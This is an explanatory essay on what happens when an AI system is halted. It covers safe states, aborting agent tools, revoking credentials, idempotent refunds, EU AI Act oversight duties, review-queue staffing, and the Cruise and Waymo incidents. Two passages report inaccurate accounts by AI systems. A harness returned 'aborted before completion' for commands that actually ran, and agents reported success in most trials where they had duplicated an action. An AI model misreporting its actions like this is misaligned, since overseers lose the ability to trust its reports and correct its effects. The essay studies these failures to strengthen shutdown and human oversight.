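# What a Halted AI System Does Next: Human Review, Reversion to an Earlier Version, and Read-Only Operation

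## What is left to settle when an AI system is halted

Companies and public bodies increasingly let AI systems carry out tasks as well as answer questions. They may pay out money, book appointments, change records or lock accounts, often with nobody watching the individual step. Sometimes people have to stop such a system while it still has work to do, because it has begun to make errors, someone has tampered with it, or a regulator has forbidden its use. A halt is any intervention that stops an AI system, or one of its functions, requests or actions, before it would have stopped by itself. The fallback is whatever handles the work afterwards.

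Even when a halt works perfectly, some actions are left half finished, new requests keep coming, and people who had arranged their work around the system have to manage without it. How serious this is depends on what the system did and how much of it has stopped.

### A bank's assistant

In a hypothetical example, a bank's assistant is a language model with access to customer accounts and the payment system. Of the 100 requests it receives every hour, day and night, 70 are questions (about the fee for a transfer abroad, for instance), 25 are requests for refunds, and 5 are requests to freeze an account, perhaps because a customer has lost a card. The assistant normally handles 95 requests alone. The other 5, all refunds or freezes, go to four human reviewers, who spend six minutes on each. That is half an hour of work per hour, shared among four people, so the reviewers normally have time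 to spare.

The smallest halt at this bank would stop one action. A monitor, which is a program that checks what the assistant is about to do, might block a €4,000 refund on a €40 order and leave everything else running. A slightly larger halt would end a whole request, and with it the customer's conversation with the assistant. If the bank's staff switch off the refund tool, 25 requests an hour can't be handled in the usual way, and the other 75 go on as before. If the language model itself becomes unavailable, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did during its suspension in 2026, all 100 requests are affected. The largest halt stops a fleet, meaning every running copy of a system, which here might include the assistants for mortgages and business accounts.

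The choice of fallback depends on how much of the system is halted. A single blocked refund can go to a reviewer, who has time for it. If a model becomes unavailable, so does any backup that runs on it.

Monitors, operators, suppliers and governments can all order a halt, but each has only part of the relevant information. The monitor acts within a fraction of a second, with little information beyond the action it is checking. The bank, as operator, knows its customers but may not know what is wrong with the model. The supplier's engineers may understand the fault without knowing which payments are under way at the bank.

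Public authorities are usually further from the system and slower to act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act. Under it, the AI Office in Brussels supervises many of the AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The Office can withdraw or recall such a system from the market. If national authorities ask it to step in, it should tell them within four months whether it intends to. A withdrawal or recall order would at least give an operator time to prepare, which a monitor's block does not.

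### What remains after the halt

Suppose the assistant instructs the payment system to refund €40 and is halted before the payment system replies. The refund is an in-flight action, one that had begun but was not confirmed as complete when the halt came. The money may or may not have moved, because the payment system keeps processing instructions it has already received after the assistant stops. If a reviewer resends the instruction, the customer may receive €80, but if nobody does, the customer may receive nothing.

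Most customers don't know about the halt and keep writing, so the bank should expect another 100 requests in the next hour and 2,400 over the next day, including 600 for refunds and 120 for freezes. If every request went to the four reviewers, requests would arrive two and a half times as fast as the reviewers could handle them.

The arrangements people have made around an AI system are harder to see in a log. A bank with a reliable assistant may well have cut its telephone staff, moved its experienced clerks to other jobs and told customers to report stolen cards in the chat window. These changes stay in place when the assistant stops, so a customer who finds her card missing at three in the morning still opens the chat window.

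### Safe states and ways of failing

Engineers of machinery, vehicles and aircraft have worked on this kind of problem for far longer than AI developers have, and four of their terms are useful here. A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain for some time without causing unacceptable harm. A stopped car is in a reasonably safe state if it is parked on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, but not if it is in the middle lane.

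The words "for some time" matter in that definition because how long a halt stays safe depends on which task has stopped. The bank could leave questions about transfer fees unanswered until morning and few people would suffer, but an hour without account freezes could let a thief keep spending from one of the accounts. A half-sent refund is not in a safe state until somebody has found out whether the money moved, even if the assistant has stopped acting.

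A system fails closed if it blocks the action when it fails. A ticket barrier that stays shut when it loses power fails closed, which annoys some passengers. A system fails open if it allows the action when it fails, like an electrically locked fire exit that unlocks in a power cut. The exit's designers accept that a thief might get in because a locked exit might trap people in a fire.

Both terms refer to the action and not to its consequences, which can mislead. If the assistant fails closed on refunds, money stays in the bank and customers wait. If it fails closed on freezes, a stolen card keeps working, so the setting that sounds cautious is the dangerous one. A bank that picks one setting for the whole assistant will get one of the two functions wrong. The bank also needs to decide in advance whether refunds continue unchecked or stop if the monitor crashes.

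Sometimes neither refusing nor permitting is enough, because stopping the function would be dangerous. A fail-operational system can keep performing an essential function after a failure. A twin-engine airliner, for example, can fly on and land after one engine fails. This protection costs more than a stop button, since somebody has to buy and maintain the second engine. It also depends on the two engines not sharing a fault. Contaminated fuel could stop both, just as one supplier's outage could stop two assistants that a bank had bought as backups for each other.

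### What can take over

There are four groups of fallbacks, which an operator can combine. For example, the operator can send freezes to people while the assistant keeps answering questions.

| Fallback | How it works | What the bank keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Requests go to reviewers or other staff, or customers complete the task themselves | All three kinds of request, but slowly | Far more requests than people to handle them |
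| An earlier version (rollback) | The bank replaces the running version with one that it used before | All three kinds, at normal speed | Old faults return, and the systems around it may have changed |
| A simpler or less capable system | A fixed set of rules or a smaller model takes over; for a single request or conversation, a switch of model is a model fallback | Routine questions, perhaps small refunds | More errors or refusals on difficult cases |
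| The same system in read-only mode | The assistant can look up and report but cannot change anything outside itself | The 70 questions | Refunds and freezes still need someone to carry them out |

Microsoft recommends several of these in a design pattern for AI products. Under this pattern, a system that is too uncertain to act passes the task to an earlier technology, a simpler version of itself, the user or support staff. Designers should consider the pattern for safety-critical applications, services that must respond quickly, and services that must stay available under a contract.

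Most of Microsoft's warnings concern the moment of transfer. A fallback may come too late to help or be unable to handle the original problem. Frequent, noticeable fallbacks disrupt people's work. When a person has to take over, the signal may be unclear or late, and the person may not know how to take control or what to do next. The four reviewers could face all of these problems in their first ten minutes, when their screen fills with refunds but doesn't show which ones the assistant had already begun.

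Whether to tell users about the change is less settled. In Microsoft's view, users may not notice a small difference between the usual system and its replacement. If they would notice, designers should consider telling them or letting them choose, particularly when the stakes are high. Some users may prefer a familiar older method to a more accurate new one. A handover to a person always calls for notice, with enough time to consent or react.

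This is sensible design advice, though Microsoft gives no figures on how often each problem occurs. The pattern is also designed for a milder situation than most halts, in which an otherwise working system cannot handle a single request. The system can then choose when to act and can warn the user. When a supplier withdraws a model at noon, the system may have no control over the timing, and every customer needs the warning at once.

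### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that AI systems it classes as high-risk can be stopped, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring, border control or medical devices. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page, with consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, sets out requirements for human oversight. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must supply the system in a way that lets its overseers intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 14(4)(d), they must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse a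 single output. Both duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue about how elaborate the stop needs to be.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in police, migration, border and asylum work where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. The article leaves the size of the human team open for every other system.

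Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, comes closest to addressing fallbacks. The original wording of Article 15(4), given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Because both clauses use "may", a backup is optional, and a provider can make its system robust in another way.

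*Recital 75*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces among the Act's explanatory paragraphs, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms by which a system safely interrupts its own operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. On that reading, a provider's plan could qualify as fail-safe even if the system serves nobody after it stops.

None of this is legally binding yet. Under the original timetable, the last of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union used the Omnibus to postpone the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were late. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The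 EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, and companies should not count on another extension.

A high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company could therefore run an unchanged system for years without the stop that Article 14 describes.

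These articles may not apply to the invented bank. Its assistant does not assess anybody's creditworthiness, and a piece on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, explains that a system intended mainly to detect fraud does not count as high-risk. In doubtful cases, a bank can consult the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The invented bank would face the same practical problem whether or not the articles applied.

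For systems that do fall under the Act, the largest gap is that Article 14 does not define "safe state". It also does not specify how fast the stop must work, what should happen to actions already in progress, or who serves the people still waiting. Article 15 is similarly vague. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the appliedAI Institute's engineering guide to Article 15, starts from the observation that the Act does not clearly define the three terms in the guide's title.

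Spain's supervisory agency for AI, AESIA (2025), went a little further in a non-binding guide to human oversight. It advises that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy, and also mentions a business continuity plan for recovering the process that the system supported. The plan is a useful addition because Article 14 covers only deactivation. But AESIA does not define a safe state either, and one of its examples, a smart insulin pump, shows why a definition is needed. A doctor approves each dose that the system proposes. Immediate deactivation would stop a wrong proposal, but the patient would still need insulin.

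AESIA also acknowledges that a person often cannot intervene in every action when the volume is high, but it still recommends human approval for most high-risk uses, even at high volume. It does not explain how a deployer with too few people should manage.

More detail may come from the Commission guidelines that the Omnibus provides for on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the articles on stopping and robustness. It may also come from prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that European standards bodies are writing and that AESIA listed as unfinished in December 2025. The law firm Arthur Cox reported in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the first standard to gain official status under the Act covers quality management under Article 17, and that providers who follow it are presumed to comply with that article. Until something comparable exists for human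 oversight, each provider has to work out what a safe state is for its own product.

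## Bringing the system to a safe stop

To stop its assistant safely, a bank refuses new work, withdraws the assistant's permission to act, and sorts the in-flight actions into finished, not started and unknown. It then resolves the unknown ones, saves the state and tells everyone who depends on the assistant. In an emergency, it may have to withdraw the permission first. If the bank only switched off the server, it would not know which refunds had gone out, and other programs might resend their unanswered requests.

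### Draining and aborting

Once the bank refuses new requests, it has to decide whether to let those already under way finish (draining) or cut them off where they are (aborting).

How long a drain takes depends on how long the tasks take. If each of the bank's 25 hourly refunds takes three minutes from the customer's message to the payment system's confirmation, then on average 25 × 3/60 = 1.25 refunds are under way at any moment, and the drain takes about three minutes. Draining an assistant that spends two days collecting documents for a mortgage would take two days. Draining also relies on the system to finish its work correctly, which is reasonable before a planned change of supplier but not if someone has tampered with the assistant. The bank can also drain for five minutes and then abort whatever remains.

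Aborting an AI agent (a system that acts through tools) does not reliably stop a tool that is already running. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six software frameworks for building agents and found in each at least one set-up in which a tool took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. Often the tool was running in a separate thread, a parallel strand of the program that the framework could not interrupt, so the tool kept working after the framework stopped waiting for it.

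Time limits had similar faults. One framework, CrewAI, reported a timeout only after the late work had finished and taken effect. OpenAI's Agents SDK avoided the problem by not allowing time limits on the kinds of tools it could not interrupt.

Khan used tiny test programs without a language model, so the results show that the fault exists but not how often it causes damage. They also suggest that having tasks report back regularly could prevent the fault. On Temporal, an engine for running long tasks, a task that did this received the cancellation and changed nothing, while the same task without the reports made its change after the cancellation.

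The records can also be wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test of a harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. In all three trials, the testers interrupted a 30-second command and the harness immediately returned "aborted before completion", even though the command then ran to the end and made its change. Three trials on one harness are weak evidence about others, but a reviewer who found that message beside a refund would probably send the refund again.

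### Withdrawing permission to act

A language model only produces text. When an AI system makes a payment, another program carries it out using the password or digital key to the payment account. Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that conventional measures, such as revoking that password or key or cutting the connection, will therefore stop the system whatever the model produces.

Revoking the credential stops future payments but not always those already sent. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that check permission when they accept a request from services that check it when they carry the request out. If the payment system checks only on acceptance, revoking the credential at 14:01 will not stop a refund it accepted at 14:00.

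The assistant may also have left behind things that can still cause changes after the main program has ended. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists stored tasks, triggers, messages to other providers and credentials derived from the original one. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which is about testing agents, therefore recommends a shutdown controller that cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules, revokes access and then checks for anything that could restart. The controller needs complete records of which task started which, or it may have to interrupt unrelated work too.

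The bank should take care not to revoke too much, because its reviewers will soon need to look up payments.

### A refund without a confirmation

A refund counts as finished if the payment system has confirmed it. It counts as not started if the assistant never sent the instruction, but the bank can be sure of that only if the assistant logs each instruction before sending it. The status of every other refund is unknown.

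Suppose the assistant sent the €40 refund from the earlier example at 14:00, and the bank halted the assistant five seconds later. At 14:01 a reviewer opens the customer's account and sees no refund. The account page may be slow to update, so three possibilities remain.

| What happened to the instruction | Customer receives if nobody resends it | If the reviewer resends it as a new refund |
|---|---|---|
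| It never arrived | €0 | €40 |
| The refund went through, but the confirmation got lost | €40 | €80 |
| The payment system is still processing it | €40 | €80 |

Checking the account page again doesn't necessarily prevent a duplicate refund. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this for any request that creates a new effect each time it runs. Suppose the reviewer always resends a missing refund within a time *T*, and the account page lags behind the real payments by up to *λ*. If the original refund takes longer than *T* + *λ* to go through, the page looks the same as if the instruction had never arrived. The reviewer resends the refund, both refunds go through, and the customer gets €80.

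If the payment system guarantees a maximum processing time, *Δ*, the reviewer can tell whether the refund went through by waiting *Δ* + *λ* after the original instruction before checking the page. With a two-minute guarantee and a three-minute lag, an empty page at 14:05 would mean that the refund had failed. Li notes that few services publish such a guarantee.

A better solution is to make the request idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Freezing an account is already idempotent, because freezing it again changes nothing. The assistant can make a refund idempotent by attaching a unique label, called a key, to the instruction. The payment system carries out the instruction with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. If the reviewer resends the refund with the same key, the customer gets €40 in every row of the table.

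Li measured how often models duplicate an action when they can't tell whether their request succeeded. The study ran 25,930 trials on simulated services with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The trials used time-outs and server errors, but an unanswered request leaves the same uncertainty after a halt. When the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of trials, because they checked before resending. When the original request was still in progress, the same check found no completed action, and the models duplicated it in 56% of trials. In a comparison of four models, offering keys for every such action cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

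Waiting worked less well when delays were unpredictable. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of trials. Software that attached keys automatically reduced this to 6% and cut the average trial from 50 simulated minutes to 1.5.

A repeated request must carry its original key. None of the 432 requests that the models re-sent with their first key produced a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 first sent without a key did. A bank could easily send a new key by mistake if its reviewers enter refunds on a form that creates one each time. Keys can also expire, after which a repeated request may count as a new payment.

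If the bank has neither a valid key nor a guaranteed processing time, the reviewer should leave the refund marked as unknown, ask the payment provider and tell the customer about the delay. Zhu and colleagues say such a handover should contain the original requests, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the work still to do and the steps the reviewer may take. In their 37 invented scenarios, an elaborate planning program and three simpler methods each certified a safe completion in 28. All four had a full list of the possible outcomes and delays, which a real bank would not have. Some refunds will therefore stay unknown for a while under any procedure, but the bank probably doesn't need an elaborate planner for the rest.

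### Undoing part of a task

Sometimes the halt comes partway through a task. The assistant may have paid the refund and marked the order as returned, but not yet told the warehouse to expect the parcel. The bank or the shop must then either finish the task or undo what the assistant has done.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a way to keep long database jobs from holding up short ones. A long job is split into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga. The database either completes them all or runs compensating transactions to amend the part it has completed. If the steps are T₁, T₂ and T₃ and the job fails after T₂, the database would usually run C₂ to compensate for T₂, then C₁ for T₁.

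A compensating action is a new action and doesn't erase the old one. The bank can ask for its €40 back, but the customer may have spent it, and a sent email can only be followed by an apology. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that compensation doesn't necessarily return the data to their original state. It also recommends idempotent steps, because the compensation may itself fail and need repeating. Zhu and colleagues note that a time-out during compensation creates another action whose outcome is unknown, so a hurried attempt to undo a refund that may not have gone through can leave the bank unsure about two payments.

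Several recent designs apply these ideas to AI agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS has a separate agent that undoes recorded actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating action and its details, and the model may invent them. This objection is strong after a halt, because the model may be the faulty part.

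*Cordon* (2026) instead holds back an agent's external effects, such as payments, until it has checked the whole task. If the agent is halted before then, there are no payments to recover. However, the customer waits longer, and a halt just as the payments go out would still leave it unclear which ones arrived.

Operators can also sort actions before anything goes wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classes them as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for the last group. At the bank, an account freeze might be only partly compensable, since staff can lift the freeze but can't undo its effects on a customer who was unable to buy a train ticket in the meantime.

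Most research on long-running agents pays little attention to stopping them safely. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any mechanism for reversing changes. Existing tests may also be too mild, since a halt can interrupt hundreds of tasks at once. *UndoBench* (2026), which measures recovery separately from ordinary skill, warns that a high score with one fault at a time doesn't guarantee resilience when failures spread.

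### Saving the state and telling others

Before the program ends, the bank needs to save the assistant's unconfirmed instructions with their keys and times, its unfinished conversations and any approvals still open. Reviewers need these records immediately, and the bank will need them again when it decides whether to restart the assistant. Perez examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found none that fully specifies what an operator must preserve.

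The bank should store all this as a record, not as a list of jobs that another program will pick up. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that saved instructions and shared memory can affect other agents after the original run has ended, and that stopping an agent can set off new activity. A monitoring program might restart the assistant because it no longer responds, or the shop's software might resend every unanswered refund request under a new key. The bank therefore has to notify some dependent systems before the halt or at the same moment, even though notification comes last in the usual list.

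### When stopping does the harm

Stopping a system is itself an action, and its effects depend on what is happening at the time. An escalator has a very simple stop, a red button that anyone may press, but Perez points out that an unwarranted stop can injure riders.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), includes a safe stop in its rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a lane. When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, asking the driver to take over. An earlier UNECE text explains that any screen the driver has been using for something else must switch off then. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond. If the driver doesn't, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should stop it with as little danger as possible to people in and around it.

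The car has to keep driving during those ten seconds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the current series of amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. A system that asks for help must therefore be able to keep working after a fault, at least until help arrives.

A manoeuvre meant to reduce risk can cause injury. On 2 October 2023, another car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. Fortune (2024) reported the findings of the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise had hired to investigate. The robotaxi ran over the woman and stopped. It then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (about six metres) while she was pinned beneath it. She suffered severe injuries.

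Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car standing in traffic may cause another. Here it was the wrong choice because the car had the wrong information. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises three errors that Exponent found: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023, before these findings came out. In the recall notice, which the US road safety regulator NHTSA quotes, Cruise acknowledged that a car might try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

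Staying put is not always safe. A car that stops on a level crossing has to move, and many cars that each stop correctly can block a city's streets, as happened when a fleet of Waymo robotaxis stalled. Before a system can treat a stop as safe, it must determine its own condition, who or what its next movement would affect, how long the resulting state will stay tolerable, and whether anyone is coming to take over.

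A faulty system is a poor source of this information. Cruise's car chose its response based on the same mistaken picture of the collision. Li similarly found that software agents reported success in 90% of the trials in which they had duplicated an action. The bank should therefore check the payment system's records before accepting the assistant's account of what it has done.

### Functions without a safe state

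For some functions, even with better information, every available way of stopping causes unacceptable harm before anyone can step in. An airliner in flight, for example, has to keep flying until it lands. At night, the bank's account-freezing function is almost such a case. The bank can't safely stop it, and freezing every account as a precaution would leave all its customers unable to pay for anything. The bank must still be able to freeze individual accounts during the halt, either through a clerk on call or a simpler program.

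Operators can also limit beforehand how much harm a stop can do. Perez gives the example of railways, which can't stop a train instantly but use speed limits and gaps between trains to make the braking distance acceptable. The bank could similarly allow no more than ten unconfirmed refunds at once and cap each at €100, so that resending them all by mistake would cost at most €1,000.

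## How a human review queue fills up

Requests keep arriving after the bank has safely stopped its assistant, and its four reviewers are the obvious people to answer them. They would fall behind, and the bank can calculate beforehand by how much.

### Arrivals, capacity and backlog

The arrival rate, λ, is the number of cases that reach the reviewers in an hour. The service time is how long a reviewer spends on one case. At six minutes per case, one reviewer finishes 10 cases an hour. This rate is μ, so a team of *c* reviewers can finish *c*μ cases an hour. Utilisation, ρ, is the arrival rate divided by the team's capacity, or λ/(*c*μ).

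The bank's four reviewers normally work at a utilisation of 5/40, or 0.125. If a halt sends them every request, utilisation rises to 2.5, which means requests arrive 2.5 times as fast as the reviewers can handle them. The backlog then keeps growing, although the reviewers can choose which customers wait.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a cap on what enters a review queue, gives a simple formula for this growth:

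Q(t+1) = max(0, Q(t) + A(t) − K)

Q(t) is the review time needed to clear the backlog at the start of period t, A(t) is the review time that new cases add, and K is the time the reviewers have available. At the bank, new cases add ten hours of work every hour, and the four reviewers can do four hours of it, so the backlog grows by six hours of work, or 60 cases, every hour.

An eight-hour halt would therefore leave 480 cases waiting. Once the assistant returns, the reviewers again receive five new cases an hour, leaving time for 35 old ones. They need 480/35, or about 14 hours, to clear the backlog, so the halt disrupts service for nearly 22 hours in total. If they work in order of arrival, a customer who writes just before the assistant returns waits 12 hours. The bank could shorten the wait by handing the waiting questions back to the assistant, if it trusts the assistant again.

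Little's law connects the size of a queue to the time people spend in it:

L = λW

L is the average number of open cases, λ is again the arrival rate, and W is the average time from a case's arrival to its completion. If the bank's records show an average of 50 open cases and 100 arrivals an hour, the average case takes half an hour. The bank can calculate this without timing individual cases. The law holds whatever order the reviewers work in, but it describes long-run averages, so it can't predict waits while a backlog is growing.

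### How many reviewers are enough

If an average of 100 cases arrive each hour and ten reviewers can finish exactly 100, the average wait grows without limit because the cases arrive irregularly. Reviewers who run out of cases in a quiet spell can't save that time for the next busy one, and the team has no spare capacity to catch up.

The Erlang C formula estimates the wait for larger teams. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most take less than the average time and a few take much longer (an exponential distribution), that any reviewer can take any case, and that nobody gives up. The calculation starts with *a* = λ/μ, the average number of reviewers whom the work keeps busy, which is 10 here. It then needs two intermediate quantities:

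X = (aᶜ / c!) × 1/(1 − ρ)

Y = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

The probability that a new case has to wait is P = X/(X + Y), and the mean wait before review is P/(*c*μ − λ). With eleven reviewers, X is about 27,557 and Y about 12,842, so P is 0.68. The spare capacity, *c*μ − λ, is 10 cases an hour, so the mean wait is 0.068 hours, or about four minutes.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait before review |
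|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.50 | Soon certain | Grows without limit |
| 10 | 1.00 | Approaches certainty | Grows without limit |
| 11 | 0.91 | 68% | 4.1 minutes |
| 12 | 0.83 | 45% | 1.35 minutes |
| 13 | 0.77 | 29% | 34 seconds |

The queue becomes stable with eleven reviewers, and a twelfth cuts the mean wait by two thirds. The bank has four reviewers, but it could also reduce their work. For instance, if the assistant kept answering the 70 questions in read-only mode, the reviewers would have 30 requests an hour and a utilisation of 0.75.

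*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the same formula to cases that agents refer to people. It compares the expected wait with the time in which someone can still reverse the action. If the wait is longer, human review comes too late even though the queue is stable. The operator then has to add staff, refer fewer cases, block that type of action or refuse it by default.

At the bank, this comparison suggests putting freezes first. Five freezes an hour take half an hour of work, which four reviewers can manage even during a full halt. When all four are busy, one of them finishes a case every minute and a half on average, so a freeze at the head of the queue would wait about that long. The bank would have to identify the freezes without the assistant's help, perhaps with a separate "lost card" button in the chat window.

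### Where the formula is too optimistic

Erlang C describes ordinary days, and several of its assumptions fail during a halt.

Many cases can arrive at once because they share a cause. Suppose a shop charges 200 customers twice and they all write to the bank within ten minutes. A team of twelve reviewers with spare capacity for 20 cases an hour needs ten hours to clear the extra requests, so waits that day can be much longer than its average of 1.35 minutes. A halt can also cause a surge if everyone whose conversation broke off immediately starts a new one.

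Reviewers also slow down when they get tired or meet unfamiliar cases. If the eleven reviewers take six and a half minutes per case instead of six, the long-run mean wait rises from four minutes to about 37. At 6.6 minutes they have no spare capacity. A bank that estimated service times from quiet days could easily make an error of this size.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that checking less can be a rational response to a long queue, because every minute a reviewer spends on one case delays all the others. In the model, reviewers under pressure let more of an AI system's drafts through unchecked and spend less time on those they do check. Some of the errors they miss come back later as new work.

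Customers who ask again have a similar effect. If one in eleven requests, including repeats, leads to another, total arrivals reach 110 an hour and eleven reviewers are fully occupied. Longer waits probably prompt more repeats, which make the waits even longer. The bank can limit this by acknowledging each request and merging duplicates before a reviewer opens them.

The bank might also have a smaller model draft replies for the reviewers. Whether this helps depends on the spread of working times as well as the average. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, which treats the team as a single server, the mean wait is

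W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + s²)/2 × m

Here W is only the wait before review begins, m is the average working time per case (including later corrections), and s² measures how much these times vary around m. The exponential distribution used in Erlang C has an s² of 1.

Suppose a reviewer checks a draft in two minutes, but one draft in twenty contains a missed error that later takes an hour to correct. The average handling time falls from six minutes to five, but s² rises to nearly 7. The mean wait more than doubles for a team that had been at 50% utilisation, but falls by about a third for one that had been at 95%, because the time saved matters more when a team is close to its limit. An overloaded bank could benefit from the drafts, but only if checking and correcting them takes less time in total than answering by hand.

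### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut in San Francisco showed how quickly one cause can fill a queue. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across major roads, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at or in the middle of junctions. Fortune reported that other drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five at the junction outside his flat.

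The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the day. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car would sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm its reading of the situation. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested.

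Each request was reasonable on its own, but hundreds of cars sent one for the same reason at about the same time. Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently, which rules out this kind of surge. The waiting cars also took up road space, so they could hold up other cars, including other robotaxis that could then send requests of their own. In an ordinary queue, a waiting case doesn't usually create more cases.

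Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident was an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the problems began. Queueing theory supports this view, since every extra hour at a utilisation above 1 adds to the backlog. Even with an early suspension, the cars would have had to find somewhere to park without help.

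On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the events. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times, and that first responders moved at least two. At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

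SFCTA also puts the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500. That is hard to reconcile with Fortune's report that Waymo operated hundreds in the city, though the higher number may count repeated stops by the same cars. The retrievals and the delayed ambulance are stronger evidence of harm.

At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said the surge had delayed its responses to both the cars and the hotline for first responders. City officials said one response had taken almost an hour. Waymo should have answered a firefighter with a robotaxi blocking the road before a car that needed help with a traffic light, but it evidently had no effective way to ensure that.

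Smith suggested this kind of weakness in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, soon after the blackout. He had seen companies in the industry with poor systems for sorting, queueing and reassigning requests when there were too many, and thought this could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those from a staff shortage alone. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so staff might have to free particular cars first, which answering requests in order of arrival would not necessarily do. He presented this as speculation, alongside other possibilities such as a loss of wireless communications. Waymo's later account of a spike and a backlog fits his explanation, but does not show whether poor sorting made the delays worse.

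Waymo has since changed how often its cars request help and how its staff respond. It began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It told the hearing that it had also adjusted the driving system, given its hotline dispatchers more training and introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

Having the cars request checks less often is probably the more effective change, because no realistic team could answer every car at once. However, it removes a human check in unusual conditions. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars rarely needed the check, but Waymo hasn't published how many crossings involved one or how often an employee corrected the car.

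### Staffing for the average and for the surge

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported in February that about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The agents answer specific requests but don't watch or steer the cars, and a car may reject their advice.

Seventy agents may well be enough on a normal day. Waymo says that an interaction typically lasts seconds. If each took 30 seconds, the agents could answer 8,400 requests an hour, nearly three for every car in the fleet, and would finish 7,000 requests in less than an hour. But if 1,000 cars asked at the same moment, the last would wait about seven minutes, which is a very long time for a car standing in a junction, though it would be short for a refund request.

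The true figure could be higher, because each agent may handle only the request types Waymo has certified them for. The 30 seconds is also an assumption, since Waymo has not published its handling times or its staffing on the day of the blackout.

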